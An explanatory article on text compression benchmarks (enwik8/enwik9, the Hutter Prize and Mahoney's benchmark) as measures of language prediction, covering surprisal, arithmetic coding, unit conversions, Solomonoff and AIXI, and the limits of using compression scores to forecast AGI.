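# Text compression benchmarks as measures of language prediction, and their use in forecasting artificial general intelligence

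## What does a compression ratio on text measure?

A text compression benchmark is a fixed text file with a public ranking of programs by how small they can make the file without losing any information. The best programs predict the text by estimating the probability of every possible next character at each point, and better estimates give a smaller compressed file. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, train on the same task, so the size of a compressed file and a language model's training score measure the same quantity. Since 1999, some researchers have treated a human-level score as a sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. From 2017, several forecasters extended the trend in scores to estimate when AGI might arrive.

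A compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size. Matt Mahoney's *Data Compression Explained* (2010), a handbook by the programmer behind one of the benchmarks, divides every compressor into a model and a coder. The model estimates the probabilities of symbols, and the coder uses them to write the text in bits, with shorter codes for more probable symbols. Mahoney considers coding a solved problem but not modelling, so good compressors differ mostly in how well they predict.

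### Surprisal, entropy and cross-entropy

The surprisal of a symbol is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the predictor gave that symbol before it appeared. A symbol with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and one with probability 0.99 has about 0.014 bits. A symbol with probability 0 would have infinite surprisal, so working compressors give every possible symbol a nonzero probability.

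The surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its symbols. This is because the probability of the text is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given all the text before it, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

Entropy is the average surprisal for a predictor whose probabilities are exactly those of the source. If the source produces symbol x with probability p(x), its entropy is

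H(P) = Σ p(x) log₂ 1/p(x).

*Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), by the mathematician Claude Shannon, describes the entropy of a language as the average number of binary digits needed per letter when the language is encoded as efficiently as possible. Shannon had proved three years earlier that no code can use fewer binary digits per letter on average.

A real predictor has probabilities q(x) of its own, and these differ from the source's. Its average surprisal is the cross-entropy, Σ p(x) log₂ 1/q(x). For every symbol, log₂ 1/q equals log₂ 1/p plus log₂ p/q, and averaging both sides over the source gives

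cross-entropy = entropy + KL divergence.

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)/q(x), is the average number of extra bits needed because the predictor's probabilities are wrong. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the predictor matches the source.

A source that produces A three times in four and B once in four, with no pattern in the order, has an entropy of 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits per symbol. A predictor that gives each letter a probability of one half averages 1 bit per symbol, so its KL divergence from the source is 0.189 bits. A predictor that gives A a probability of 0.99 averages 1.672 bits, a divergence of 0.861, because each B has a surprisal of 6.64 bits. A predictor can therefore always favour the likelier letter and still score badly if its probabilities are far off.

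Nobody knows the true probabilities of the source that produces a text. We can measure a predictor's average surprisal on a particular file, which estimates the cross-entropy if the file is long and typical of its source, but we can't tell how much of that is entropy and how much is KL divergence. Mahoney illustrates the difficulty with the digits of π. A model that gives every digit a probability of 0.1 needs about 415,241 bytes to encode a million of them, and no coder can do better with that model. Yet programs as short as 52 bytes print π. A poor compression ratio may mean that the data are random, or only that the model has missed the pattern, and no general procedure can tell which. The size of a compressed file, plus that of the decompression program, therefore gives an upper bound on the entropy of a text but no lower bound.

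### How a predictor becomes a compressor

The link between surprisal and file size is exact enough to check by hand. Arithmetic coding, which became practical in the 1970s, represents a whole message as one number between 0 and 1. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece for each possible first symbol, with widths equal to the predictor's probabilities. It keeps the piece for the actual symbol, divides that piece in proportion to the predictor's new probabilities, and repeats this until the message ends.

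Suppose an alphabet has only four symbols, t, h, e and a stop mark, and the message is "the" followed by the stop mark. The probabilities below are invented. They change at each step because each prediction depends on the letters so far.

| Symbol | Probabilities of t, h, e, stop | Interval kept | Width | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.000 |
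| h | 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.737 |
| e | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.11 to 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.515 |
| stop | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.194 to 0.32 | 0.126 | 0.737 |

In the second row, the encoder divides the interval from 0 to 0.5. The letter t takes the first tenth, up to 0.05, and h the next six tenths, up to 0.35. The final width, 0.126, is the product 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6, which is the probability the predictor assigned to the whole message. The message's surprisal is the sum of the last column, 2.99 bits.

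The encoder now outputs the shortest string of binary digits whose range lies entirely inside the final interval. Each further digit halves the range. Three digits are too few, because 001 covers 0.125 to 0.25, which starts too low, and 010 covers 0.25 to 0.375, which ends too high. The four digits 0100 cover 0.25 to 0.3125, which fits. So a message with 2.99 bits of surprisal takes 4 bits. With a predictor that had learned nothing and always gave each symbol a probability of one quarter, the message would take 8 bits.

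The small excess does not grow with the message. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives the code length as the total surprisal rounded up to a whole number of bits, plus one bit, so the excess is always below two bits. Rounding inside a real computer adds a negligible amount. The older Huffman method gives each symbol a whole number of bits and can waste up to one bit on every symbol (Witten, Neal and Cleary, 1987, *Arithmetic Coding for Data Compression*). It wastes the most on symbols the model is nearly sure of, which are the most common kind when the model is good. With arithmetic coding, the compressed size of a large file in bits is, for all practical purposes, the summed surprisal.

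Training a language model is therefore the same as training a compressor, as Delétang and colleagues point out. The training loss is the model's cross-entropy on text, and lowering it shortens the arithmetic code. Conversely, any compressor implies a probability for each possible next character. If adding a character lengthens the output by k bits, its implied probability is 2 to the power of −k. Delétang and colleagues used this to generate text with gzip, an ordinary file compressor. It produced near-gibberish, while a large language model given the same opening wrote coherent sentences.

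The decoder repeats the encoder's cuts. It receives 0100, which is 0.25, and gets the predictor's probabilities for the first letter. Since 0.25 falls in the piece from 0 to 0.5, that letter is t. The decoder then gets the probabilities for the letter after t, finds 0.25 in the piece from 0.05 to 0.35, and writes h. It continues this way until the stop mark. This works only if the decoder's predictor gives exactly the probabilities that the encoder used. If the decoder's copy gave h a probability of 0.3 after t, and e a probability of 0.5, the piece for h would end at 0.2 and the number 0.25 would fall in the piece for e, so the message would be wrong from the second letter on.

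Decompressing the file also requires the predictor, which can be supplied in two ways. An adaptive compressor and its decompressor start from the same blank model and update it on the text processed so far, so the program can be small. The alternative is to supply a trained model, which may be much larger than the text. Delétang and colleagues found that Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, compressed enwik9 (the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia dump of March 2006) to 8.9% of its size, or 1,408.9% counting the parameters. The Human Knowledge Compression Contest offers a cash prize for compressing that file, and its *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* therefore adds the length of the model to the length of the code. Without this rule, an entrant could put the whole text in the decompression program and submit an empty archive.

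A good ratio on one kind of text is weak evidence of a good ratio on other data, because no program can shrink every file. There are fewer short strings than long ones, and Mahoney calculates that a compressor can shorten less than 0.4% of all strings by even one byte. A compressor works well on English because its model assigns high probability to strings that look like English and almost none to the rest.

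### One score in several units

Researchers report compression in at least half a dozen units, including bits per byte. If a compressor turns a file of 1 billion bytes into one of 107,261,318 bytes, the result contains 858,090,544 bits, since a byte is eight bits. That is 0.858 bits for each byte of the original, compared with 8 for an uncompressed file.

A nat is a unit of surprisal based on the natural logarithm instead of the base-2 logarithm, and one bit is 0.693 nats. A token is the unit that a language model predicts, often a word or part of a word. Perplexity is the number of equally likely choices that would give the same average surprisal. For example, eight equally likely tokens have a surprisal of 3 bits each, so an average of 3 bits per token is a perplexity of 8.

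| Unit | Calculation | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio | compressed size ÷ original size | 10.7% |
| Compression factor | original size ÷ compressed size | 9.32 |
| Bits per byte | 8 × compression ratio | 0.858 |
| Bits per character | bits per byte × bytes per character | 0.875, at 1.02 bytes per character |
| Nats per token | bits per byte × 0.693 × bytes per token | 2.38, at 4 bytes per token |
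| Token perplexity | e to the power of nats per token | 10.8 |
| Word perplexity | 2 to the power of bits per word | 35, at 6 bytes per word |

The numbers of bytes per character, token and word here are assumptions; in practice one has to count them in the text being measured. *From Characters to Tokens* (2025) derives the conversions from the fact that a text's total surprisal under a given model is the same whichever unit one divides it by. To go the other way, from a reported loss in nats per token to bits per byte, *Byte Language Models* (2026) multiplies the loss by the number of tokens, then divides by the number of bytes and by the natural logarithm of 2.

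Results labeled "bits per character" are sometimes measured in bits per byte. The two units are equal for plain English letters, but in the usual encoding an accented letter takes two bytes and a Chinese character usually three. Mahoney uses "bits per character" to mean compressed bits per uncompressed byte. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) notes that several published results on enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of the same Wikipedia dump, are labeled "bits per character" but are in bits per byte. The discrepancy is small on mostly English text, but it may matter to a forecaster extrapolating the last tenth of a bit.

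Perplexity also makes differences look larger than they do in bits. *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Token perplexity on held-out text fell by 13%, from 312.78 to 271.47, while bits per token fell by about 2.5%, from 8.29 to 8.08. The new tokenizer also produced slightly more tokens per character (0.443, up from 0.436), so bits per character fell by only 1%.

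### Scores that do not compare

Scores in different units can be converted by arithmetic if the text is available, but other differences between scores have no conversion factor. The difference that matters most for the forecasts is the alphabet. Shannon's experiments, in which people guessed a text letter by letter, used only the 26 letters and the space, without capitals or punctuation. Mahoney gives their result as between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. A predictor with no information about English would score log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits per character, on that alphabet and 8 bits per character on raw bytes. One bit per character is therefore a compression factor of 4.75 on Shannon's alphabet and 8 on raw bytes.

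The result of 0.858 bits per byte is not directly comparable with Shannon's range, though it falls numerically in the lower half. The Wikipedia file contains capitals, punctuation, digits, names in other scripts and formatting markup. Dates and foreign surnames are hard to guess and raise the average surprisal, while the brackets that close a link lower it, because they are almost certain once the link has opened and so add bytes but hardly any bits. One cannot tell from the units which effect is larger. A safe comparison would test both predictors on the same characters of the same passage, since two passages can differ in predictability even when they share an alphabet.

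A compression ratio also depends on how much preceding text the compressor can use. On the whole of enwik9, Delétang and colleagues measured 32.3% for gzip and 23.0% for LZMA2, a stronger general-purpose compressor. When they split the file into separate pieces of 2,048 bytes, so that neither program could use text from earlier pieces, gzip did slightly better than LZMA2, at 48.1% against 50.0%.

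Perplexity depends on the unit it is averaged over. Word perplexity averages over words and token perplexity over tokens, and a word may be one token or several. If a model has a token perplexity of 10 and each word makes one and a half tokens on average, its word perplexity is 10 to the power of 1.5, or about 32. Comparing that 10 with another model's word perplexity of 32 would make two equal models look far apart. Word-level tests also often replace every rare word with a single placeholder, and predicting that some rare word comes next is much easier than predicting which one. Two token perplexities aren't comparable either if the tokenizers differ. Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel (2026), in *Objective vs. Search*, observe that token perplexity is biased against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences, because the same total surprisal is averaged over fewer tokens.

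Bits per byte avoids this because the number of bytes depends only on the text, so many papers call it independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo dispute that description. They considered untrained models, which give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Such a model's score is the number of tokens per byte times log₂ of the vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary lowers the first factor and raises the second, but the two changes do not cancel, and on English web text the score is best at around 24,000 tokens. The score depends on the tokenizer because its builder chose frequent strings as tokens, so equal probabilities over those tokens already favour ordinary English. When the tokenizer instead cuts text into blocks of fixed length, with every possible block in its vocabulary, the untrained model scores exactly 8 bits per byte at any block length.

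The tokenizer is part of the compressor, so its effect on the ratio belongs in a measure of compression. But that effect can mislead someone who reads a difference in bits per byte as a difference in what the models themselves have learned. The tokenizer also affects the ratios of trained models, and not always in the same direction. Delétang and colleagues found that replacing single characters with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens improved a very small model's ratio on enwik9 from 22.9% to 19.3%, but worsened that of a model with 38 million parameters from 6.4% to 9.0%.

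### From a score to a date

An AI timeline forecast estimates when a defined event, such as the arrival of AGI, will happen, either as one date or as probabilities spread over many years. To extrapolate from a benchmark, a forecaster fits a curve to the best scores over time, chooses a score to represent human performance, and finds the date when the curve reaches it. Suppose the best score has fallen from 1.20 to 1.00 bits per character in four years. A straight line reaches 0.80 in four more years and 0.60 in eight. A curve that flattens out towards 0.70 takes longer to reach 0.80 and never reaches 0.60. The choice of curve and threshold can therefore move the date by years or remove it. The threshold must also match the scores' units, so one measured on Shannon's 27 symbols should not be plotted with scores in bits per byte. Fitting a curve cannot establish that a system which predicts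 text as well as people do will be able to do their intellectual work, so the forecaster must assume this to turn the crossing date into a date for AGI.

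## Why was text compression proposed as a test of intelligence?

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing machine intelligence by having a judge exchange typed messages with a machine and a person. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. The Turing test gives only a pass or a fail, and the result depends on who takes part. At the Loebner competition, an annual version of the test, some of the human participants tried to mislead the judges by claiming to be computers. Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed instead using the machine's language model to compress ordinary English text, and counting a result of 1.3 bits per character or less as artificial intelligence.

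*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) credits David Dowe with a forerunner of this idea, a 1997 proposal to add a compression requirement to the Turing test. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) explains that this would exclude a machine that passed by looking up its answers in an enormous table.

### From perfect prediction to the Turing test

Mahoney's argument begins with the premise that human conversation follows a probability distribution, so that every string of text s has some probability P(s). Suppose a machine could calculate P(s) for any string. Given a question q, it could work out the probability of each answer a as

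P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q),

where qa is the question followed by the answer. If it chose its answers with these probabilities, they would have the same distribution as a person's, and the judge could only guess. Since compression is optimal only when the predictor's probabilities equal the source's, a machine that compresses human dialogue optimally must have the probabilities it needs to pass the Turing test.

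Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, a web page he last updated in 2009, assumes for simplicity that the judge and the human contestant share the same P, and that the judge can use it to recognise an unlikely answer. He argues that dropping either assumption helps the machine. A judge who expects people to differ will excuse some odd answers, and a judge who cannot recognise an unlikely answer will miss some mistakes.

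The 1999 paper has a formal version, with one distribution for each participant: L for the human contestant, M for the machine and J for the judge, who uses J as an estimate of how people answer. The judge sees replies h from the human and m from the machine, and knows only that one set is human. By Bayes' rule, the odds the judge gives to m being human are J(m)/J(h). The logarithm of these odds is the surprisal of h minus the surprisal of m, both under J, and its average over many conversations is

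H_J(L) − H_J(M).

H_J(L) is the cross-entropy of the human's replies under the judge's probabilities, and H_J(M) is the cross-entropy of the machine's replies. The machine passes when H_J(M) is no greater than H_J(L), meaning its replies are on average no more surprising to the judge than the human's.

As an invented example, suppose that people asked for the capital of Alaska say Juneau 80% of the time and Anchorage 20%, and that the judge's probabilities are the same. The human's replies then have an average surprisal of 0.72 bits. A machine that always says Juneau has an average of only 0.32 bits, so it passes. It would fail as a compressor because it gives Anchorage a probability of 0 and so has no code for that answer. Mahoney considers compression the more stringent test because optimal compression requires matching L exactly, while a machine can pass the other test without doing so.

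The result depends on the judge knowing nothing about how machines answer. A judge who had noticed that machines never make the common mistake could identify a machine that way. Mahoney prevents this by allowing no communication between judge and contestants before the test.

The threshold of 1.3 bits per character is the upper end of Shannon's range for the entropy of English and does not follow from this proof. Cover and King obtained the same upper bound in later experiments with people. The best program in Mahoney's full paper compressed *Alice in Wonderland*, reduced to Shannon's alphabet, to 1.87 bits per character. He took the gap as further support for his test because it showed that compression, like artificial intelligence, was still unsolved.

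The proof applies to a machine whose probabilities equal those of human dialogue. A machine that scores 1.3 bits per character on a novel may still be well above the novel's entropy, and it may make different errors from a person with the same score. Mahoney later argued that 1.3 was too high and estimated the entropy of English text at about 1 bit per character, which would make his original threshold too easy to meet.

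### What a reader needs to fill the gaps

Mahoney's second argument for the test is that people use many kinds of knowledge to predict text. To complete "roses are r_", a reader can use the facts that a vowel usually follows an initial r, that an adjective is likely after "are", that roses have colours, and that they are often red. This knowledge affects which sentences people write, so it affects the probabilities a compressor has to estimate.

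The Human Knowledge Compression Contest's FAQ has a longer example. It removes twelve words from a Wikipedia passage about how web documents represent characters, and asks what a reader would need to restore them. Some of the gaps are these:

| Text around the gap | Missing words | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| "valid in ___ and ___ documents" | HTML, XML | Matching: the same words came before "documents" earlier |
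| "can be ___ by a series" | represented | Grammar: the form of the verb after "can be" |
| "each ___ can manifest directly" | character | Meaning: the passage has just mentioned sequences of characters |
| "there are ___ types" | two | Counting: the passage goes on to name two types |
| "character data and ___ ___" | attribute, values | Knowledge of markup languages |

A reader filling a gap in a text can use the words on both sides, but a compressor usually works from left to right. When it reaches "two", the list of types has not yet appeared, so it can't work out the number by counting them. Understanding "two" helps later, when the compressor can assign a high probability to the list ending after its second item. For an ideal predictor, the total surprisal of the passage is the same whether the number or the list is predicted first.

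The FAQ concludes that a program able to restore text as well as a person should count as having the same understanding, which is a proposal about how to use the word "understanding". The example supports this proposal by showing that filling the gaps requires real knowledge. But a program could reach the same average as a person by being better at matching and worse at counting.

### The ideal predictor and the ideal agent

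Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who funds the contest, has a separate argument that does not depend on human conversation. It starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string, which is low for the digits of π. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used the same idea to define an ideal predictor. Consider every program p whose output begins with the data x seen so far, and give each one a weight that halves with every additional bit of its length ℓ(p):

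ξ(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p).

The probability of a next symbol is the total weight of the programs that print it next, divided by the total weight of all programs that match the data so far. Short programs have the most weight, so the predictor favours short descriptions.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives a limit on the total error of Solomonoff's predictor when a program produces the sequence without any randomness. The error at each step is the probability that the predictor gave to everything other than the actual next symbol. However long the sequence, the sum of the squared errors is at most 0.347 times its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. If that program has 400 bits, the sum is at most 139, so the predictor can give the actual next symbol a probability below one half no more than about 550 times. For random sources,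 Solomonoff proved that the predictions converge to the true probabilities if a program can compute those probabilities.

Hutter adds decision theory to turn predictions into actions, with an agent choosing the action that has the highest expected reward. His ideal agent, AIXI, treats its environment as an unknown program. It considers every program consistent with its experience, gives shorter programs more weight, as Solomonoff did, and takes the action with the highest average future reward. Mahoney's *Rationale* describes Hutter's work as a proof that the best behaviour is to guess the shortest program consistent with all observations. But AIXI averages over all the consistent programs, and Hutter presents its universal optimality as a claim he expects to be true.

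The proof for prediction does not extend to action because an agent sees only the results of what it does. For example, an agent might have to choose between two doors that lock behind it. One leads to a room with rewards and the other to a room without, and nothing outside shows which is which. Whichever door the agent chooses would be the wrong one if the rooms were swapped, and it cannot go back. An agent in the room without rewards could predict everything there perfectly and still earn nothing. Hutter therefore says that no active agent can have a guarantee like the one for prediction.

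Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is a weak guarantee. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents that start with knowledge of the Earth would do better on Earth than AIXI, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) then proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the environments Hutter considered, so the property doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that always does the same thing.

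No computer can implement either ideal exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity or Solomonoff's probabilities in general. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes an approximation that combines a practical compression method with a search over possible actions, and reports promising results.

Hutter's theorems support the link between short descriptions and good predictions, but they do not establish that a particular score on a Wikipedia file amounts to general intelligence. The contest's FAQ argues informally that if a program compresses enwik9 better than a human, it will predict better, "and hence should be smarter". The idea remains influential. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), which names the Hutter Prize as its original inspiration, uses a neural network to approximate Solomonoff's ideal compressor.

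### From the ideal to a benchmark score

Mahoney's and Hutter's theorems concern a perfect predictor, but a benchmark compares imperfect ones, so a program that compresses a file to a size 1% smaller than another program does may be no better at answering questions. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) also objects that a specialised compressor would need thousands of lines of code to handle Wikipedia's formatting, which diverts effort from language.

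The contest's FAQ replies that about 75% of enwik9 is clean text, and that people also produced the tables and links in the rest. According to the FAQ, most progress will probably come from programs that learn rules from the data, and such programs would compress other texts well too. Mahoney is more cautious, and writes that nobody knows whether the benchmark will lead to artificial intelligence. He believes that a program that compressed the file as well as people can predict it would have solved language modelling, but he regards building a model for a particular purpose as a different problem.

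A more serious problem is that the abilities of most interest may save very few bits. Suppose a program that can't count gives "two" a probability of one quarter in the passage about characters, while one that can count is almost certain of it. Counting then saves about 2 bits. At 1 bit per character, the passage takes about 470 bits, so the saving is less than half a percent. A slightly better model of spelling or common phrases could save as much without being able to count.

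The defence of the test is that every good compressor already exploits the simple patterns, so further improvement has to come from deeper ones. Mahoney tested this by swapping pairs of letters, words or phrases in a Thomas Hardy novel, which disturbed its spelling, grammar or meaning without changing the size of the file. He found that the better compressors made greater use of grammar and meaning. However, swapping phrases also breaks up common sequences of words, so a program that only counted such sequences would also compress the altered text less well. In the *Rationale*, Mahoney wrote that none of the common types of compressor modelled text beyond the level of words.

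Some of the remaining bits encode a choice of wording and have little to do with understanding. Mahoney calculates that if a writer could express an idea in 1,000 different ways, recording the exact choice takes about 10 bits, five times the saving from counting in the example above. According to the FAQ, wording choices add the same number of bits for every contestant. That makes the ranking fair, but it also means a large difference in understanding can appear as a small difference in file size.

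Prediction also leaves out goals and actions. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes Solomonoff's method as solving only passive prediction problems. Legg and Hutter acknowledge the criticism that a powerful compressor might not easily become a general-purpose artificial intelligence. When discussing other passive tests, they write that success in the real world requires more than being "an insightful spectator".

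Hutter responds by adding decision theory to the predictor. Mahoney's argument doesn't need this, because the only actions in a typed conversation are replies, and the formula for P(a | q) supplies them. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) answers differently, saying that prediction describes the system's task and does not limit what the system is. It argues that at the level where an AI predicts tokens, people predict their next sensations. If this is right, a system trained on prediction could have goals, but a low compression ratio still wouldn't be evidence that it could pursue them well.

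### Prediction beyond human ability

Both Mahoney's threshold and the contest's FAQ compare machines with people, but the task leaves room for machines to improve beyond the human level. Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting all the text on the internet requires more intelligence than the people who wrote it had. His main example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Someone writing the line "8633, 89, 97" can choose 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a predictor reads 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. For large enough primes, multiplication is still easy, but no known method of factoring is practical on an ordinary computer.

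Less artificial text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper records what happened in an experiment, and a news story reports events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. Predicting which mistake a person will make requires detailed knowledge of them, even though they can make it without effort.

This undermines one step in Mahoney's reasoning. He writes that people must implicitly know P(s), because their speech and writing follow it. He cites experiments in which listeners understood speech through noise better when it formed meaningful sentences, as evidence that people use the same model to produce and recognise language. But whoever wrote the list of primes produced text from a distribution without being able to calculate the probability of the next number. People can therefore write text that they cannot predict well, and their prediction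 scores may be well above the text's entropy. A machine could beat the human score and keep improving, so a forecaster has no reason to expect the trend to flatten there.

One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* grants that we can learn little from the lowest possible loss about the loss a given system can reach. Lists of primes are also rare, so a model's average loss barely rises if it never learns to factor. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) rejects the stronger claim that a perfect predictor of text would be able to answer everything. If a text contains a question about the cause of a disease that nobody understands, the best prediction is the explanation that people are likely to write, whether or not it is correct.

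## How do the compression benchmarks work, and what do their records show?

Two public contests apply the proposals of Mahoney and Hutter to the Wikipedia file enwik9 and its first tenth, enwik8. The files are in XML, with labels for each article's title, date and contributor. These labels, along with tables, links and other markup, make up the quarter of enwik9 that is not clean text.

Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* (LTCB) ranks programs by the compressed size of enwik9 plus the size of a zip archive containing the decompression program. Anyone may enter, and there is no prize money. Running time and memory do not affect the ranking, so contributors choose whichever settings give the smallest file. The March 2026 list has 215 entries, with totals from 107 million to 996 million bytes. Mahoney's *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* requires, among other conditions,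 free access to the program and a result that others can verify.

The Human Knowledge Compression Contest, better known as the Hutter Prize, pays for improvements under much tighter limits. Hutter started it in 2006 with enwik8. In 2020 he moved it to enwik9 and raised the nominal fund tenfold, to €500,000. An entrant submits a compressor, which must turn enwik9 into a program that reproduces the file without any input. The rules allow 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk space, and forbid graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most researchers train neural networks. The time limit is 70,000/T hours, where T is the machine's score on a standard speed test. On one of the test machines, which has a single-core score of 1,427, the limit is 49 hours.

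If the previous record is L bytes and the new one is S bytes, the award is

€500,000 × (L − S) / L,

with a minimum improvement of 1%. In September 2024 Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll reduced the record from 112,578,322 to 110,793,128 bytes, an improvement of 1.59%, and received €7,950. Before any payment, the public has at least 30 days to comment on the entry, and the winners have to publish their source code.

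Hutter also counts the size of the compressor, which LTCB does not count. If he limited only its running time, an entrant could spend months producing an archive on a supercomputer, then submit a "compressor" that contained the archive and copied it out. LTCB lists Orav and Knoll's program, fx2-cmix, at 110,351,665 bytes. The prize's total is 441,463 bytes larger because it includes the compressor, whose size Bowery (2024) gives in *Begin 30 Day Comment Period On Kaido Orav's fx2-cmix*.

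### Why the program's size counts

Both contests count the size of the decompression program towards the total. An entrant therefore saves nothing by moving the whole text from the archive into the program, because the program still has to store the text in some form. The current record is the smallest total anyone has achieved.

Storing only part of the text brings little gain either. A good adaptive compressor uses many bits for an unusual phrase the first time, and far fewer after that because it has learned to expect it. A stored copy would save the bits used for the first occurrence but add about as many to the program. Entrants therefore store only material that shortens the archive by more than its own length, such as compact word lists. A very small neural network can also save more space than it takes up. The Hutter Prize submission *cmix-obias* includes 23,002 bytes of weights that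 its author trained in advance.

The Human Knowledge Compression Contest's FAQ explains that a byte of program counts as much as a byte of archive because, if it counted half, an entrant could halve the total by moving the entire archive into the program, without predicting anything better. Hutter also considers the objection that this rule rewards people for making their programs short and unreadable. He replies that most decompression programs are smaller than 100 kilobytes, so shortening them would save well under the 1% needed for a prize.

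### From repeated strings to mixed predictions

The LTCB list contains several generations of compression methods. The running times below come from different machines, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Method | Program | Total size (bytes) | Bits per byte | Compression time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | gzip | 322,630,796 | 2.58 | 1.7 minutes |
| Dictionary, long memory | xz | 197,368,568 | 1.58 | 1.6 hours |
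| Prediction by partial matching | ppmd | 183,976,014 | 1.47 | 15 minutes |
| Prediction by partial matching | durilca'kingsize | 127,784,888 | 1.02 | 23 minutes |
| Context mixing | paq8hp12any | 132,375,726 | 1.06 | 10 hours |
| Context mixing | cmix v21 | 108,244,767 | 0.87 | 7.2 days |
| Neural network trained during compression | nncp v3.2 | 107,261,318 | 0.86 | 2.8 days |

A dictionary method replaces repeated strings with pointers to earlier occurrences. In gzip, each pointer gives how far back to go and how many characters to copy, and it can reach back only 32 kilobytes, a few pages of text. The xz program uses the same idea but can look back over the whole file, which accounts for much of its advantage over gzip. Both programs can copy "the United States" if it has occurred before, but neither records how often "States" follows "the United".

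Prediction by partial matching counts which character has followed each recent sequence of characters. Suppose "the Unite" has occurred 41 times, followed by "d" 40 times and "s" once. The program gives "d" a probability a little below 40/41, because it reserves some probability for characters it has not yet seen in that position. If the sequence is new, the program drops the first character and looks up "he Unite", and it keeps shortening the sequence until it finds a match. The match must be exact and unbroken, so having seen "born in Vienna in 1870" many times does not help it predict what follows "born in Graz in 18".

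Context mixing, the method of the PAQ family of programs, uses many models at once. One model may look at the last four characters, another at the previous word, and another at the characters directly above in a table. Delétang and colleagues note that PAQ8's models can match contexts with gaps in them, which partial matching cannot do. Each model gives a probability that the next bit is 1, and a mixer combines them by

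ln(p / (1 − p)) = Σ wᵢ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)),

where pᵢ is the probability from model i and wᵢ is its weight.

The formula is easier to follow in odds. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. If both models have a weight of 1, the mixer multiplies the odds to get 36 to 1, a probability of 0.973. This is higher than either model's estimate, which is reasonable if the two rely on different evidence. If they rely on much the same evidence, weights of one half are better and give odds of 6 to 1, or 0.857. After each bit, the mixer raises the weights of the models that favoured that bit and lowers the weights of the others. The cmix program combines roughly two thousand models, which is why it needs a week and about 31 GB of memory.

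The methods' results overlap because compression also depends on computing resources and how the text is prepared. The best partial-matching program, durilca'kingsize, beats an older PAQ program, but it used 13 GB of memory, while the PAQ program used less than 2 GB.

### Training a network during compression

The large version of nncp that its author, Fabrice Bellard, described in 2021 has 187 million weights. At two bytes each, they would take 374 million bytes, more than three times the size of the compressed file. Bellard avoids storing them by training the network while it compresses.

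The program creates an untrained network by a fixed procedure. The network predicts the next batch of text, and the program encodes that batch with arithmetic coding, then adjusts the weights to make the batch more probable. The decoder creates the same untrained network, decodes the first batch, and makes the same adjustment, so it now has exactly the network that the encoder used for the second batch. Because the decoder rebuilds the trained weights this way, the compressed data don't need to include them. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) gives pseudocode for the encoder and decoder, in which the compressed data consist of the training code and the encoded text.

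With this method, the compressed size depends on how fast the network learns as well as how well it eventually predicts. Suppose two networks each average 2 bits per byte while learning and 0.8 bits per byte afterwards. If the first needs 100 MB of text to reach 0.8, it compresses enwik9 to 25 + 90 = 115 MB. If the second needs 300 MB, it compresses enwik9 to 75 + 70 = 145 MB. An ordinary test at the end of training would give the two networks the same score.

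In *NNCP v2*, Bellard (2021) found that his network learned too slowly from a single pass. He therefore had the program stop every 500,000 symbols and retrain on the last 10 million, so it went over each part of the text about 20 more times. The decoder can do the same because it has already recovered that text. The version with 187 million weights compressed enwik9 to 112,219,309 bytes and one with 56 million weights to 114,217,584, compared with 115,714,367 for the cmix version of the time. Bellard warns that the encoder's and decoder's networks are certain to match only on identical hardware and software.

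Because of its slow start, nncp still trails cmix on the smaller file, enwik8. Excluding the decompression programs, nncp v3.2 compresses enwik8 to 14.9 MB and cmix v21 compresses it to 14.6 MB. On enwik9, nncp does better, at 106.6 MB compared with 108.0 MB for cmix.

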